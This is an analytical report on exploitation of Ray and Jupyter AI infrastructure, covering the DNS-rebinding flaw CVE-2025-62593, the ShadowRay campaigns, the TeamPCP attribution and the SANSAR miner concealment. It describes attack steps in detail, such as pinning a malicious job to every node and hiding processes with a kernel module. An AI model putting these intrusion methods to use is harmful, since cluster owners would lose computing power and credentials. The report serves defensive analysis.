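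A comment in Ray's code, which OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces, calls this check "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass". The specification for Fetch, the browser feature that scripts use to send requests, lets scripts change the header, which the developers thought was impossible. Firefox and Safari follow the specification, but a bug in Chrome stops scripts from changing the header, which happened to protect Chrome users.

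A false header alone was not enough, because the same-origin policy still applied. The attack that became CVE-2025-62593 got around the policy with a much older trick called DNS rebinding. DNS is the internet's directory, which turns a site's name into a numerical address. The attack works like this:

1. A developer who has Ray running on her laptop opens a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. Her browser looks up the site's name and connects to the attacker's server.
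2. The attacker controls the directory entry for that name and changes it to the loopback address.
3. The script on the page sends another request to what is, by name, its own site. The browser looks the name up again and this time connects to the laptop itself. The name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats Ray and the attacker's site as one origin.
4. The script labels its request as coming from something other than a browser. Ray's check lets the request through, and Ray runs the command it contains.

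The developer doesn't have to click on anything. The attack works even if her Ray instance listens only on loopback, behind a firewall with no open ports, because the request comes from her own machine. According to OSV, an attacker can also use her browser to reach Ray clusters elsewhere in a private corporate network.

A researcher at Oligo suggested the header trick. Leitschuh added DNS rebinding and wrote a demonstration that opened the calculator on the victim's computer. It worked on several home networks around Seattle, though it sometimes took more than one try, and he thought a few corporate networks would block it. The entry has a severity score of 9.4, but an attacker would still need a victim who had Ray running and used Firefox or Safari. There are probably far fewer such people than a reader might expect from the score.

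Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, by replacing the header check with controls based on the request's origin. The token added in the same version would also have stopped the attack, because a script from another site can't read or guess it.

The new controls covered browser requests that create or change something but not requests that delete something. According to Intruder, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, a web page could therefore delete a cluster's jobs or shut down Ray Serve (the part of Ray that makes models available to users) in versions up to 2.53.0. The page could not run code this way, and Ray 2.54.0 fixed this.

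Jupyter's browser flaw of 2016 was milder than CVE-2025-62593, because it did not let a web page run code.

### RondoDox and the CISA listing

RondoDox is a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices that its operators use to flood websites with traffic and mine cryptocurrency. In *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho describes tracking it for the security company Bitsight from May 2025 to February 2026 using honeypots, decoy machines that record what attackers send. The operators tried 174 different exploits in that time, often several unrelated ones on the same machine, and made as many as 15,000 attempts in a day.

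Godinho's honeypots first recorded an attempt to exploit CVE-2025-62593 on November 24, 2025, two days before the CVE entry appeared. His explanation is that a demonstration of the flaw was already available and the operators were watching for such publications.

The attempt could not have worked. RondoDox put an email address in its User-Agent header as a kind of signature, but the header began with "Mozilla", so Ray would have rejected the request. Godinho found similar errors in other RondoDox exploits and was puzzled that the operators followed new flaws so closely but exploited them incorrectly.

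The attempt was also odd because RondoDox scans the internet and sends requests straight to the servers it finds, without a browser. A program that can reach an open Ray dashboard directly doesn't need DNS rebinding and can set the header to any value. The operators were in effect trying to exploit Ray's missing login, which had been public for two years, and they failed because they imitated a browser. Their attempt is therefore poor evidence that anyone was attacking developers through web pages. By early January 2026, the honeypots recorded RondoDox using only two exploits, and neither was for Ray.

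Better evidence of real attacks came on August 17, 2026, almost nine months after the fix, when CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Federal civilian agencies had until August 20 to update Ray or stop using it. That deadline comes from Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on June 10. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria agencies must now use to rank flaws: whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much it lets them do afterward. The directive also requires agencies in some cases to check whether an intruder got in before the update.

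The listing shows that somebody had exploited the flaw, but not who or how. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA does not publish such details and that the entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "unknown". The entry's wording, which cyber.trackr.live's *Ray-Project Ray Code Injection Vulnerability* copies, mentions Firefox and Safari. That could come from the original advisory, so it doesn't establish that the attacks went through browsers. Saglam accepted the listing as accurate and said that only CISA's assessment of attackers' activity had changed. Nothing public connects the listing to RondoDox.

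The listing fits Leitschuh's explanation of why CISA had not listed Ray's missing login, since this flaw has a fixed version.

An agency that follows the directive could still overlook the machines this flaw affects. A laptop running Ray on its loopback address is not exposed to the internet, so a team that starts with internet-facing systems may get to it last.

### What a scan can count

Shodan, Censys and FOFA are search engines for machines on the internet. They try to connect to public addresses on many ports and store the replies. To count Jupyter servers, someone searches the stored replies for a sign of Jupyter, such as the words "Jupyter Notebook" on a page. The number of matches is an estimate of how many servers are exposed. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, keeps such counts separate from its other data. Its *Dashboard overview* describes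 them as counts of exposed endpoints "without a vulnerability/security assessment".

Counting open servers requires sending each one a request that should need a credential and checking whether the request succeeds. A count of compromised servers has to rely on traces of an intruder, such as a miner or a job that the owner never submitted. Most such traces are on the machine itself, where a scan can't detect them, and logging in to a stranger's server to look for them may be illegal. A compromised machine also may not be among the exposed ones, because its owner may have closed the port after the break-in or the intruder may have come from inside the network.

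Honeypots inflate scan totals. Hammouchi and Lenzini designed one in which a single container imitates nine self-hosted services, including a Jupyter server on port 8888, with replies meant to be indistinguishable from those of real software. A scan that looks for signs of Jupyter would probably count it. In August 2026, Censys removed some hosts from a count of industrial control systems after further inspection suggested that they were not real devices.

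Exposure also changes over time. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) criticizes security companies' reports for relying on a single Shodan query, which captures one moment. Customers rent GPU machines and later release them, and a cloud provider may give a released machine's address to another customer the same day.

### How many Ray servers are exposed?

The figures that journalists repeat for exposed Ray servers come from Oligo Security. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) write that Oligo saw "a few thousand" at the time of its first research, published in March 2024. For November 2025 they give both "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000". They say that some of these servers are honeypots and that "a portion" is confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how large that portion is.

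The chart's caption describes more than 200,000 instances as a tenfold increase, which is difficult to reconcile with a starting figure of "a few thousand". If that means between 2,000 and 5,000, then 200,000 is 40 to 100 times as many. The text refers to "our scans", but the charts credit Shodan. One caption also calls the servers "vulnerable instances", which a search for Ray dashboards can't establish.

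Censys (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about Oligo's figure of 230,000. It found at least one of 43 AI tools at about 183,000 internet addresses in October 2025, a month before Oligo's report, and at over 294,000 some nine months later. If Oligo had counted real, separate servers, Ray alone would have outnumbered all 43 tools together at the time. This does not refute Oligo, because Ray may not be among the 43 and several servers can share an address. But the number of replies resembling Ray could have risen without more people running Ray, for example because of more honeypots after the publicity of 2024 or a change in how Shodan recognizes the software. Oligo's figure is best read as a count of replies that looked like Ray to a scanner.

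Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for 15 programs that people use to run or build on language models, and found 320,102 services as of April 20, 2025. Only 365 were Ray Serve, which they identified by its page title and port 8000. That count is far below Oligo's number from the same year, but it can't be used to check that number, because a cluster can have an exposed dashboard on port 8265 without running Ray Serve.

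These totals tend to change meaning when other writers repeat them. The Next Web describes ShadowRay as a campaign in which "more than 230,000 internet-exposed servers were scanned". Lumelsky and Elbaz had reported that this number of servers were exposed, not that the attackers had scanned them all. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite the 320,102 services and write that attackers exploited Ray "at this scale", although nearly half of those services were Ollama.

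### How many Jupyter servers are open?

Hou and colleagues found 24,531 exposed Jupyter servers in FOFA and tested a random sample of 379 by sending requests without credentials to addresses listed in Jupyter's documentation. Of the servers sampled, 53 (about 14%) responded. Many of the services they tested refused access or returned a "not found" error.

Applying that share to all 24,531 servers gives about 3,400, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,300 from sampling error alone. The number on which a stranger could run code may be lower, because a server that answers one request may refuse others. For example, Jupyter gives its version number to anyone who requests it. The sample still suggests that most people who put Jupyter on the internet had left some form of login on.

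| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | By March 2024 | Exposed Ray servers | "A few thousand" |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Exposed Ray servers, including some honeypots | "Over 200,000" and "more than 230,000" |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Exposed Ray Serve pages | 365 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Exposed Jupyter servers | 24,531 |
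| Hou and colleagues | 2025 | Sampled Jupyter servers that responded without a credential | 53 of 379 |
| Censys | October 2025 | Addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools | About 183,000 |
| Censys | Mid-2026 | Addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools | Over 294,000 |

The 14% figure can't be applied to Ray, which had no login of its own before version 2.52. Among real Ray servers running earlier versions, the share that is open is probably much higher.

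None of these rows is a count of compromised machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that attackers had compromised "thousands" of exposed Ray servers by March 2024. They use the same word for the number of servers exposed at the time, which would mean that attackers had reached a large share of the Ray servers Oligo could see.

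## What happened in the first ShadowRay campaign?

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that intruders had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. They got in by submitting jobs, as Ray's users do, through dashboards that anyone on the internet could use. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay after "shadow vulnerability", its term for a flaw that security scanners overlook.

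Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Oligo, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs. Its researchers had good evidence of what the intruders did, because they could read much of it in the clusters' records. They had weaker evidence of when the break-ins began and how much computing power the intruders controlled.

### When the break-ins began

| Date | Event |
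|---|---|
| August 28, 2023 | Bishop Fox tells Anyscale that Ray has no login |
| September 5, 2023 | An address connected with the attack begins accepting connections, according to public records |
| November 28, 2023 | The CVE catalogue publishes CVE-2023-48022 |
| February 21, 2024 | Someone installs the earliest miner that Oligo noticed |
| March 26, 2024 | Oligo publishes its findings |
| March 27, 2024 | Anyscale releases its tool for finding open ports |

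The September date comes from an internet address. After finding the miner from February 21, Oligo's researchers searched public records for an address connected with it. The address had been accepting connections on the relevant port since September 5, 2023, so they wrote that the breach "might have started before the vulnerability was disclosed". But the record shows only that a server was running at that address, and Oligo doesn't say whose it was. If it was the attacker's, which seems likelier, the attacker could have used it for something else until February. If it was the victim's, the machine was exposed by September 5 but not necessarily breached.

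A picture caption in the same post is more definite, describing a reverse shell "executed on September 5th, 2023" as the oldest that Oligo had seen on a Ray cluster. If that date came from the cluster's own list of jobs, somebody broke in that day. But the main text never mentions such a record, even where it argues for an early start. The attacker may have set up a server and used it on the same day, or the writer of the caption may have reused the date from the address. Ray also keeps its job list in the head node's memory by default, so the record could have survived only if the cluster had run for months without a restart or its owner had set up separate storage. September 5 is a possible start, but the earliest date for a miner that Oligo saw is February 21.

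SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* drops this caution and states as fact that criminals had been exploiting the missing login since at least September 2023. Oligo also wrote elsewhere in its post that some machines had been under attackers' control for "at least 7 months". SC Media's *Flaw in Ray AI framework potentially leaks sensitive data of workloads* dates the post to March 26, a little less than seven months after September 5.

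Oligo told TechTarget that it did not consider ShadowRay a zero-day, meaning a flaw that attackers use before the developer knows about it. Even if the September date is right, Bishop Fox had reported the missing login to Anyscale eight days earlier. An attacker wouldn't have needed to know about that report, since Ray's public documentation explains how to submit a job.

### From a test job to a reverse shell

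An internet scan can find Ray dashboards that respond, but it can't show which of them will run an outsider's job. The ShadowRay intruders checked this with Interactsh, a free tool that security testers also use. They submitted a short job that made the cluster look up a domain name on one of Interactsh's public servers. The server records each lookup and notifies whoever had asked Interactsh for that name, so a notification meant that the job had run.

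Oligo found this job on a compromised cluster. The intruders had written its code in base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits, so anyone who glanced at the job would not see the domain name. Oligo thinks they used the public servers to avoid detection. An honest researcher checking for open dashboards could also run a lookup like this, so by itself it is poor evidence of a crime, much weaker than the jobs that followed.

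Some of those jobs read password files, and others downloaded programs. Many clusters ran as root, the Linux administrator account, which gave the intruders immediate full control of the machine. On a machine where they lacked root access, they downloaded a publicly available script for gaining it without sudo, the usual command. None of the 59 antivirus products that checked the script on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged it.

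The intruders then installed miners. Oligo found XMRig, NBMiner and a Java program for mining a currency called Zephyr. Some copies of XMRig ran only in memory, so a search of the disk would have missed them.

A miner usually works through a pool, a service that combines many people's computing power and divides the proceeds. The command that starts the miner typically contains the pool's address and the attacker's username, and anyone who can list the machine's running programs can read them. Oligo looked up one attacker on a Zephyr pool's public leaderboard, where the account ranked 148th out of 3,216.

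That rank shows that the mining worked, but not how much money it made, because many of the other accounts may have belonged to hobbyists with one computer at home. Zephyr's mining algorithm also favors ordinary processors over GPUs, so the rank is little evidence of how the intruders used the GPUs, the clusters' most expensive parts. NBMiner, however, is made for GPUs. The intruders used several pools, and nobody has published their total earnings.

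The attackers also opened reverse shells, some of which were still active when Oligo looked. Oligo describes these as a way of keeping access. While the dashboard stayed open, the intruders could also get back in by submitting another job. But an owner who only blocked port 8265 could have left an intruder inside, because a connection that the victim's machine has already made to the outside may survive the change.

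### What the job histories recorded

Ray's dashboard lists past jobs, with the command that started each one and its output. Any visitor to an open cluster can read this list. In one job history, Oligo's researchers saw that intruders had repeatedly printed the file where Linux stores password hashes (scrambled forms of users' passwords) and had opened a reverse shell.

The list shows the intruder's command and often whether it succeeded, so Oligo didn't have to guess what happened from network traffic. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence without the victim's help.

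Other criminals could read the same list and learn that the cluster accepted strangers' jobs, what an earlier intruder had tried, and where that intruder's programs came from. Lumelsky and Elbaz later saw attackers in 2025 use error messages in job logs to fix failed code. Oligo's account of the first campaign has no example of this, though attackers could have done it then too. Many machines also kept their owners' command histories, which can include passwords typed in commands.

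The job list records the job that opened a reverse shell, but generally not what the intruder typed afterward. Oligo could therefore show that the intruders could reach credentials, models and data on many machines, but it had much less evidence of what they copied.

### Hundreds of clusters and thousands of servers

Oligo didn't name any victims, but its post mentions education, cryptocurrency, biopharma, medical and video analytics companies, and "elite educational institutions". According to Audacy's *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by Forbes, the possible victims included at least three very well-known, large organizations and dozens of smaller ones. The intruders got in through Ray, not through Slack and OpenAI as the headline suggests, though some of the clusters held access tokens for those services.

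Oligo reported in its post that attackers had compromised "thousands" of publicly exposed Ray servers and "hundreds" of clusters. Lumelsky explained in Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) that Oligo had seen hundreds of compromised clusters in three weeks, each with one public address, and that most contained "hundreds to thousands of servers". A few hundred open addresses can therefore give access to many thousands of machines.

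By that reckoning, most of the servers were not themselves publicly exposed, because only the head node, or whatever forwarded traffic to it, had to be reachable from the internet. Oligo told TechTarget that it had seen around 500 exposed addresses, which might belong to hundreds of organizations.

Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports a similar, independent count of 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard on March 28, two days after Oligo's post. Some owners may have closed their dashboards in those two days, or the two companies may have searched differently. The title of VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework but thousands were still exposed* seems to conflict with the article, which cites the count of 315.

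Censys also found a login page on 77% of those hosts. Ray had no login at the time, so the pages must have belonged to other software. Some may have come from unrelated programs on the same machine. Others may have come from a login that the operator had put in front of Ray, which would have prevented strangers from submitting jobs. Censys did not test which dashboards were open.

Oligo published no list of cluster sizes, so the number of compromised machines is much less certain than the number of clusters. If 300 clusters had 100 machines each, the intruders could have reached 30,000 machines, far more than "thousands" suggests. A few very large clusters could also account for most of the machines.

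### Was the computing power worth a billion dollars?

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost $1 billion. It based this on the clusters it had seen in the previous few weeks but did not publish the calculation. The only price it gave was $858,480 a year, the most that a GPU machine could cost on AWS without a long-term contract.

That comes to $98 an hour, about what AWS then charged for a machine with eight Nvidia H100s, which were among the best chips available. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year, but the campaign had lasted less than a year when Oligo published, even counting from September.

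| Period | Cost of one machine at Oligo's top price | Machines needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $858,480 | About 1,165 |
| September 5 to March 26 (203 days) | $477,456 | About 2,094 |
| February 21 to March 26 (34 days) | $79,968 | About 12,505 |

Some of the GPUs were also much cheaper than H100s. Oligo's example of a compromised machine had A6000s, which Nvidia makes for workstations. If a typical machine rented for $10 an hour, a year would cost $87,600, and it would take about 11,400 machines to reach $1 billion.

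The estimate is possible. Renting 30,000 machines for a year would reach it at an average of less than $4 an hour per machine. At Oligo's top price, the same rental would come to nearly $26 billion. Many combinations of cluster size, price and period can produce the published figure, so it can't be checked without Oligo's inputs.

It is also unclear what the billion dollars measures. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* keeps close to Oligo's wording and calls it the value of the machines and computing power. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, describe it as what users had to pay "for hijacked machines and compute time", but Oligo had not shown that users paid this. A company already renting a cluster would have owed most of the rent with or without a miner on it. Its loss was the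 work the miner slowed down, plus the rent on any extra machines the autoscaler added. The attackers' income was probably a small fraction of the billion dollars, since mining on rented GPUs generally earns less than the rent.

### Evidence from outside Oligo

Colter and colleagues work with MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps widely used catalogues of attack methods. Their post summarizes ShadowRay as a case study for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In December 2024, MITRE also added the campaign to ATT&CK, its general catalogue, as C0045. The ATT&CK entry cites only Oligo, so it is not independent confirmation of Oligo's account.

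The ATT&CK entry also lists, probably by mistake, a technique in which an intruder edits the files that run whenever a user opens a command line, a common way to keep access. The description beside it mentions only running commands in reverse shells, and Oligo reported no such edits in the first campaign.

Oligo called the first ShadowRay campaign the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. MITRE repeats this claim and attributes it to "security researchers". Whether the campaign was the first depends on what counts as AI infrastructure. Cado had described an intruder mining cryptocurrency on a decoy Jupyter server in 2023, although no real AI work was running there.

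Oligo's theory about the attackers is also hard to check. Its researchers saw similar patterns on many clusters and concluded from the scale of the attacks that the intruders probably belonged to "a well-established hacking group". Scale is weak evidence for that, because one person can automate job submissions to every open dashboard. The tools Oligo found were mostly free and public, and the variety of miners and pools could equally mean that several groups had found the same clusters.

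Oligo had a commercial reason to make the campaign sound serious. In its post, it argues that scanners can't catch such attacks and that companies need to monitor programs as they run, and Oligo sells that kind of monitoring. But it also published addresses and file hashes that other researchers could look for, notified many of the affected companies, and reported the OpenAI tokens it found to OpenAI. The screenshots of jobs and miners are strong evidence that break-ins happened, and doubts about the billion-dollar estimate don't weaken that evidence.

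Anyscale acknowledged that Oligo had contacted it with evidence of malicious exploitation. A spokesperson told TechTarget that, to the company's knowledge, no Anyscale customers had reported malicious activity related to the flaw. Anyscale's hosted clusters had a login, so the lack of reports from its customers is little reassurance about other Ray users. The company planned to include its port checker in Ray 2.11, due in April. It said it might collect addresses and open ports from people who ran the checker, partly to find out how common these misconfigurations still were.

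## How did later attackers take over whole Ray clusters?

In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign against Ray, which it called ShadowRay 2.0. The intruders used a single job to start their programs on every machine in a cluster. They did this through Ray's scheduler, which assigns tasks to machines, so they needed no passwords for the other machines. In August 2026 Oligo attributed the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for hiding malicious code in widely used software. In November 2026 Elastic Security Labs described another intrusion through Ray, in which the attacker falsified the victim's GPU readings to hide a miner.

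ShadowRay 2.0 began much like the first campaign, but what the intruders did after getting in was newer. Lumelsky and Elbaz found them using the same Interactsh test to learn which dashboards would run their jobs. Ray still had no login of its own, because version 2.52, which added one, came out eight days after Oligo's report. The intruders took some of their entry code from demonstrations of the flaw that other people had posted online.

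### One job for every machine

A Ray program can override the scheduler and pin a task to a specific node, for example because that node already has the right data on its disk. To do this, the program needs the node's ID, and Ray gives programs running in the cluster a list of these IDs.

Lumelsky and Elbaz recovered the code of a job that used this feature. It worked as follows:

1. The job connected to Ray and requested the list of nodes that were running.
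2. It created one task for each node on the list and pinned the task there.
3. Ray delivered the tasks, and a worker process on each node ran the command inside.
4. The command downloaded a script from GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track changes to it, and ran the script.

Ray works by running users' code on all its nodes, so anyone who can submit a job already has a way onto each of them. On an ordinary company network, an intruder usually has to find a password or another flaw to get from one machine to the next. A firewall between Ray nodes would not help much, because malicious tasks travel in the same traffic as legitimate ones.

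The list covers only the nodes running when the job starts. A machine that the autoscaler adds an hour later would stay clean until the intruders ran the job again. Oligo saw them run their programs several times but doesn't say why.

The script gave the intruders several ways to stay on a machine. A scheduled task downloaded the newest version of their code every 15 minutes, and fake system services kept the miner running. The intruders also added their own SSH key to the administrator's account. They detached their programs from the Ray jobs that had started them, so an owner who stopped a strange job in the dashboard would probably have left the miner running.

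### Victims that searched for more victims

The intruders also used compromised clusters to look for other Ray dashboards. Each compromised cluster sent the Interactsh test job to addresses around the world. When a dashboard ran the job, the intruders sent the full set of programs to the new victim, which began scanning in turn, at its own expense. This is harder to block than scanning from one server because the requests come from many reputable cloud addresses.

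Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm and refer to "exponential growth". Strictly, a worm spreads without human help. In the sequence they describe, the attackers receive Interactsh's notification and send the rest of the code, although they may have automated both steps. Oligo published no count of infected clusters over time, so nobody outside the company can check how fast the botnet grew.

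A clearer example of automatic spread dates from December 2025. Morag's analysis for the security company Flare, *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (2026), describes a scanner that downloads lists of cloud providers' addresses, searches them for Ray dashboards and Docker's control interface, and tests whether each one accepts commands. If a Ray dashboard accepts them, the scanner automatically submits a malicious job.

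Oligo also found intruders using Ray clusters to attack websites with a tool that ties up a server's connections until the server can accept no more. The attacks went to a port that mining pools commonly use, so the intruders may have been attacking competitors.

### The 60% limit and the rival miners

One of the programs counted the processors and GPUs in a cluster, then submitted a job that requested 60% of each. Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret this as a way to avoid attention, which is plausible because owners have less reason to investigate if their own jobs still start promptly.

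But Ray doesn't enforce such requests, so the 60% probably didn't limit how hard each machine worked. Oligo saw processors at 99% on several clusters, and on the largest it describes "100% CPU utilization on 60% of the cluster". The intruders seem to have run some machines at full speed and left the others alone. An owner who looked only at the cluster's average might have missed this, though it would have been obvious on the page for any busy machine. Oligo also doesn't explain how the request worked on large clusters, where the intruders would have had to divide the work because Ray places each task on a single machine.

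The intruders weren't alone on these clusters. Oligo found several groups competing for the same processors, and one group's scripts did the following to protect its share:

- They searched for other miners by name and stopped them.
- They stopped any program that used more than 25% of a processor, except the group's own miner.
- They blocked connections to mining pools that rivals used.
- They changed firewall rules to keep other attackers from getting back in.

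The 25% rule is crude because a training program easily uses that much. Oligo reports that attackers often stopped legitimate work along with rival miners. The 60% limit therefore seems less clever than Oligo suggests, since leaving room for the owner's jobs achieves little if another script stops them. Different people may have written the two scripts, or the intruders may have worried more about competitors than about owners.

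The firewall changes also affect counts of exposed servers. If an intruder blocked outside access to a cluster, it could disappear from an internet scan while the miner inside kept running.

Early versions of the code looked for machines with at least four processors, and a later version required eight. The intruders mostly mined Monero, a currency whose algorithm suits ordinary processors. In the campaign's second phase they added a program made for GPUs, and their account reached first place in a new mining pool. The pool had only a little over 100 registered miners, so first place is weak evidence of a large income. Oligo gives no total for what they earned.

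### Signs that a language model wrote the code

Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model probably wrote much of the intruders' code. The scripts contained explanatory comments and needless status messages, which criminals usually have no reason to include. One comment, "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", sounds like a response to a request. The intruders later removed all the comments in a single change, and their next repository included a long, carefully formatted list of revisions.

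These signs are all matters of style, and a person can write tidy code or copy it from someone else. Together they make the conclusion likely, especially since programmers of every kind were using AI assistants by late 2025. They don't identify the model or show how much of the work the intruders did themselves. Retellings often leave out Oligo's "likely". SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* quotes the word but elsewhere describes the programs simply as "created using AI".

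Uri Katz, Oligo's director of research, also said in CyberScoop's *Open-source software's archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought* that the programs changed faster than Oligo was used to seeing, "clearly with the help of AI". Speed is weaker evidence of AI use than the comments. The intruders had the victims' error messages to work from and could send a correction to every machine within 15 minutes, which would have made them fast even without AI. They probably didn't get in through AI either, since the flaw was two years old and working demonstrations were public.

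### Takedowns and a cluster of a thousand machines

Oligo reported the intruders' repository to GitLab, which removed it and the account behind it on November 5, 2025. Infected machines could no longer download updates from there, though miners already running could presumably continue. A replacement repository went live on GitHub on November 10. GitHub removed it on November 17, and the intruders had a new account within two hours.

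The intruders took five days to recover the first time and two hours the second. Lumelsky and Elbaz infer from this speed that the recovery was automated, but a person with a saved copy of the files could also have opened another free account and done it by hand in two hours. Removing repositories slowed the campaign only briefly, and it was still active when Oligo published its report on November 18.

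During the GitHub phase, Oligo found a compromised cluster with more than a thousand active nodes. The text of its report values the cluster at $4 million a year, while a caption for what seems to be the same cluster puts the cost of renting the hardware at more than $3 million. The report doesn't explain the difference.

At $3 million to $4 million a year, a cluster of a thousand nodes would cost 34 to 46 cents an hour per node, and less if there were more nodes. Oligo puts the price of a single Nvidia A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour, so a thousand of them would cost at least $26 million a year. The cluster therefore consisted mostly of ordinary processors or much cheaper GPUs. If the intruders used 60% of it for a week, they took computing power that would have cost about $35,000 to $46,000 to rent.

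It is less clear when the campaign began. Oligo wrote that it "could have been active since September 2024" but did not present the evidence. SecurityWeek repeats the date without the "could". The earliest dated command from a Ray cluster in Oligo's later research is from July 26, 2025.

### The attribution to TeamPCP

In its first report, Oligo knew the intruders only by an account name, IronErn440. TeamPCP became widely known in March 2026 for attacks on Trivy, which checks software for vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM, which lets developers use many language models through one interface. The group added credential-stealing code to both, so people who installed them got that code too. CyberScoop reports that the group compromised more than 1,000 software packages in less than four months. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *TeamPCP* (2026), the group has made money from extortion and from partnerships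 with ransomware gangs.

In *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026) conclude that TeamPCP was responsible for ShadowRay 2.0. They rely mainly on a domain, a control server (a machine from which attackers send commands to their victims) and an address used to log in to GitLab.

| Evidence | Connection to Ray clusters | Connection to a group or account |
|---|---|---|
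| Domain | A cluster logged a command on July 26, 2025, to download a script from it | TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed it as the group's website |
| Control server | Reverse shells that began on September 21 and 26, 2025, connected to it | Morag found it on 182 of the 185 compromised servers in TeamPCP's December campaign |
| Login address | It received reverse shells from one victim from October 15 to November 2, and from another on November 16 | Somebody logged in to GitLab from it as ironern440 between November 2 and 4 |

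The control server is good evidence, partly because it doesn't depend on Oligo alone. Morag published the TeamPCP side of the evidence in February 2026, six months before Oligo made the connection. Morag also noticed that the domain was linked to other large campaigns, one of them "exceptionally known", but did not name them because the connection was not yet strong enough.

GitLab login records link the account that held the intruders' scripts to an address used to control victims' machines. The account and the reverse shells very probably belonged to the same people, unless several criminals were sharing the address. Oligo writes that the attackers used the address for both purposes "simultaneously", but by its own dates the logins came after the first victim's shells had ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* gives the events in the right order.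 Reverse shells connected to the same address again two weeks later, which makes it more likely that one group held it throughout.

TeamPCP doesn't appear in the login records, however. Oligo can link the ironern440 account to TeamPCP only through the domain and the control server, whose traces it found on compromised Ray clusters. Several groups were fighting over those clusters, so traces of TeamPCP and IronErn440 on one machine could in principle come from two intruders. All the reverse shells on the first victim stopped at the same moment on November 2, which might suggest a single operator, but the owner could also have stopped them by restarting the machine.

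Oligo also traces the group back to 2020 through attacks on internet-facing servers that other researchers had called TA-NATALSTATUS. Those attackers used the same unusual folder name and several of the same script names, but criminals copy each other's scripts, so matching names alone would prove little. TA-NATALSTATUS also used a subdomain of TeamPCP's later website as its backup server, which is stronger evidence because the attackers would have needed access to the subdomain. But the domain's first certificates date only from May 2025, and the evidence for the earlier years relies more on names and paths.

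Lumelsky and Elbaz say they can't determine "with 100% certainty" whether the overlap reflects a rebrand, shared operators or close collaboration between related groups. TeamPCP told its Telegram followers that it had rebranded in late 2025, which supports the first possibility, although criminals have reasons to exaggerate their history. The evidence is strong enough to say that the people behind IronErn440 and TeamPCP were at least closely connected, but not that one unchanged team carried out every attack since 2020.

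Oligo thanks GitLab and Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, for independently reviewing the findings, but doesn't say whether either endorsed the attribution. MITRE ATT&CK doesn't list IronErn440 among the group's other names, but MITRE last changed the page five days before Oligo published, so the omission isn't a sign of disagreement.

Even if the attribution is right, it may not cover everyone who broke into Ray clusters in 2025. SecurityWeek describes IronErn440 as one of several attackers in the campaign, and nobody has publicly identified the others.

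TeamPCP's later code applies the same idea to Kubernetes, which can run one copy of a program on every node. Administrators use this feature for tasks such as collecting logs, but Morag found a TeamPCP script that used it to put a back door on each machine in a cluster. An intruder who can start a miner on every node can evidently also erase every node. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that by March 26, 2026, the group had added instructions to delete the files on machines set to Iran's time zone. The researchers could not tell whether those instructions ever ran, because most of Iran's internet connections were down at the time.

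Morag looked up a TeamPCP mining account with 15 machines and judged that it earned little. Stolen credentials can be worth more than mining income, which may help explain why the group turned to attacking software packages. No source shows that TeamPCP used credentials from Ray clusters in its attacks on Trivy or LiteLLM.

### SANSAR and the falsified GPU readings

In late October 2026, researchers at Elastic Security Labs observed an intruder who put much more effort into hiding a miner. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) summarizes their findings. SANSAR is the program that managed the miners.

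The intruder got in through an exposed Ray job agent, a process that starts submitted jobs on a node. Ray had offered token authentication for almost a year by then, but The Hacker News doesn't say which version the victim ran or whether authentication was enabled. The intruder first submitted jobs that listed the machine's GPUs and sent the list to an outside server, presumably to decide whether the machine was worth further effort. Another job opened a reverse shell. The intruder then added an SSH key, gained administrator access by a method the article doesn't describe, and installed two kinds of camouflage.

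One was a kernel module, which is code that an administrator can add to the kernel, the core of an operating system. Other programs depend on the kernel to find out which files exist and what else is running. This module removed the intruder's processes, folders and network connections from the lists those programs receive. The intruder also put a loader for it in the files that Linux reads early in a boot, so the module could return after a restart.

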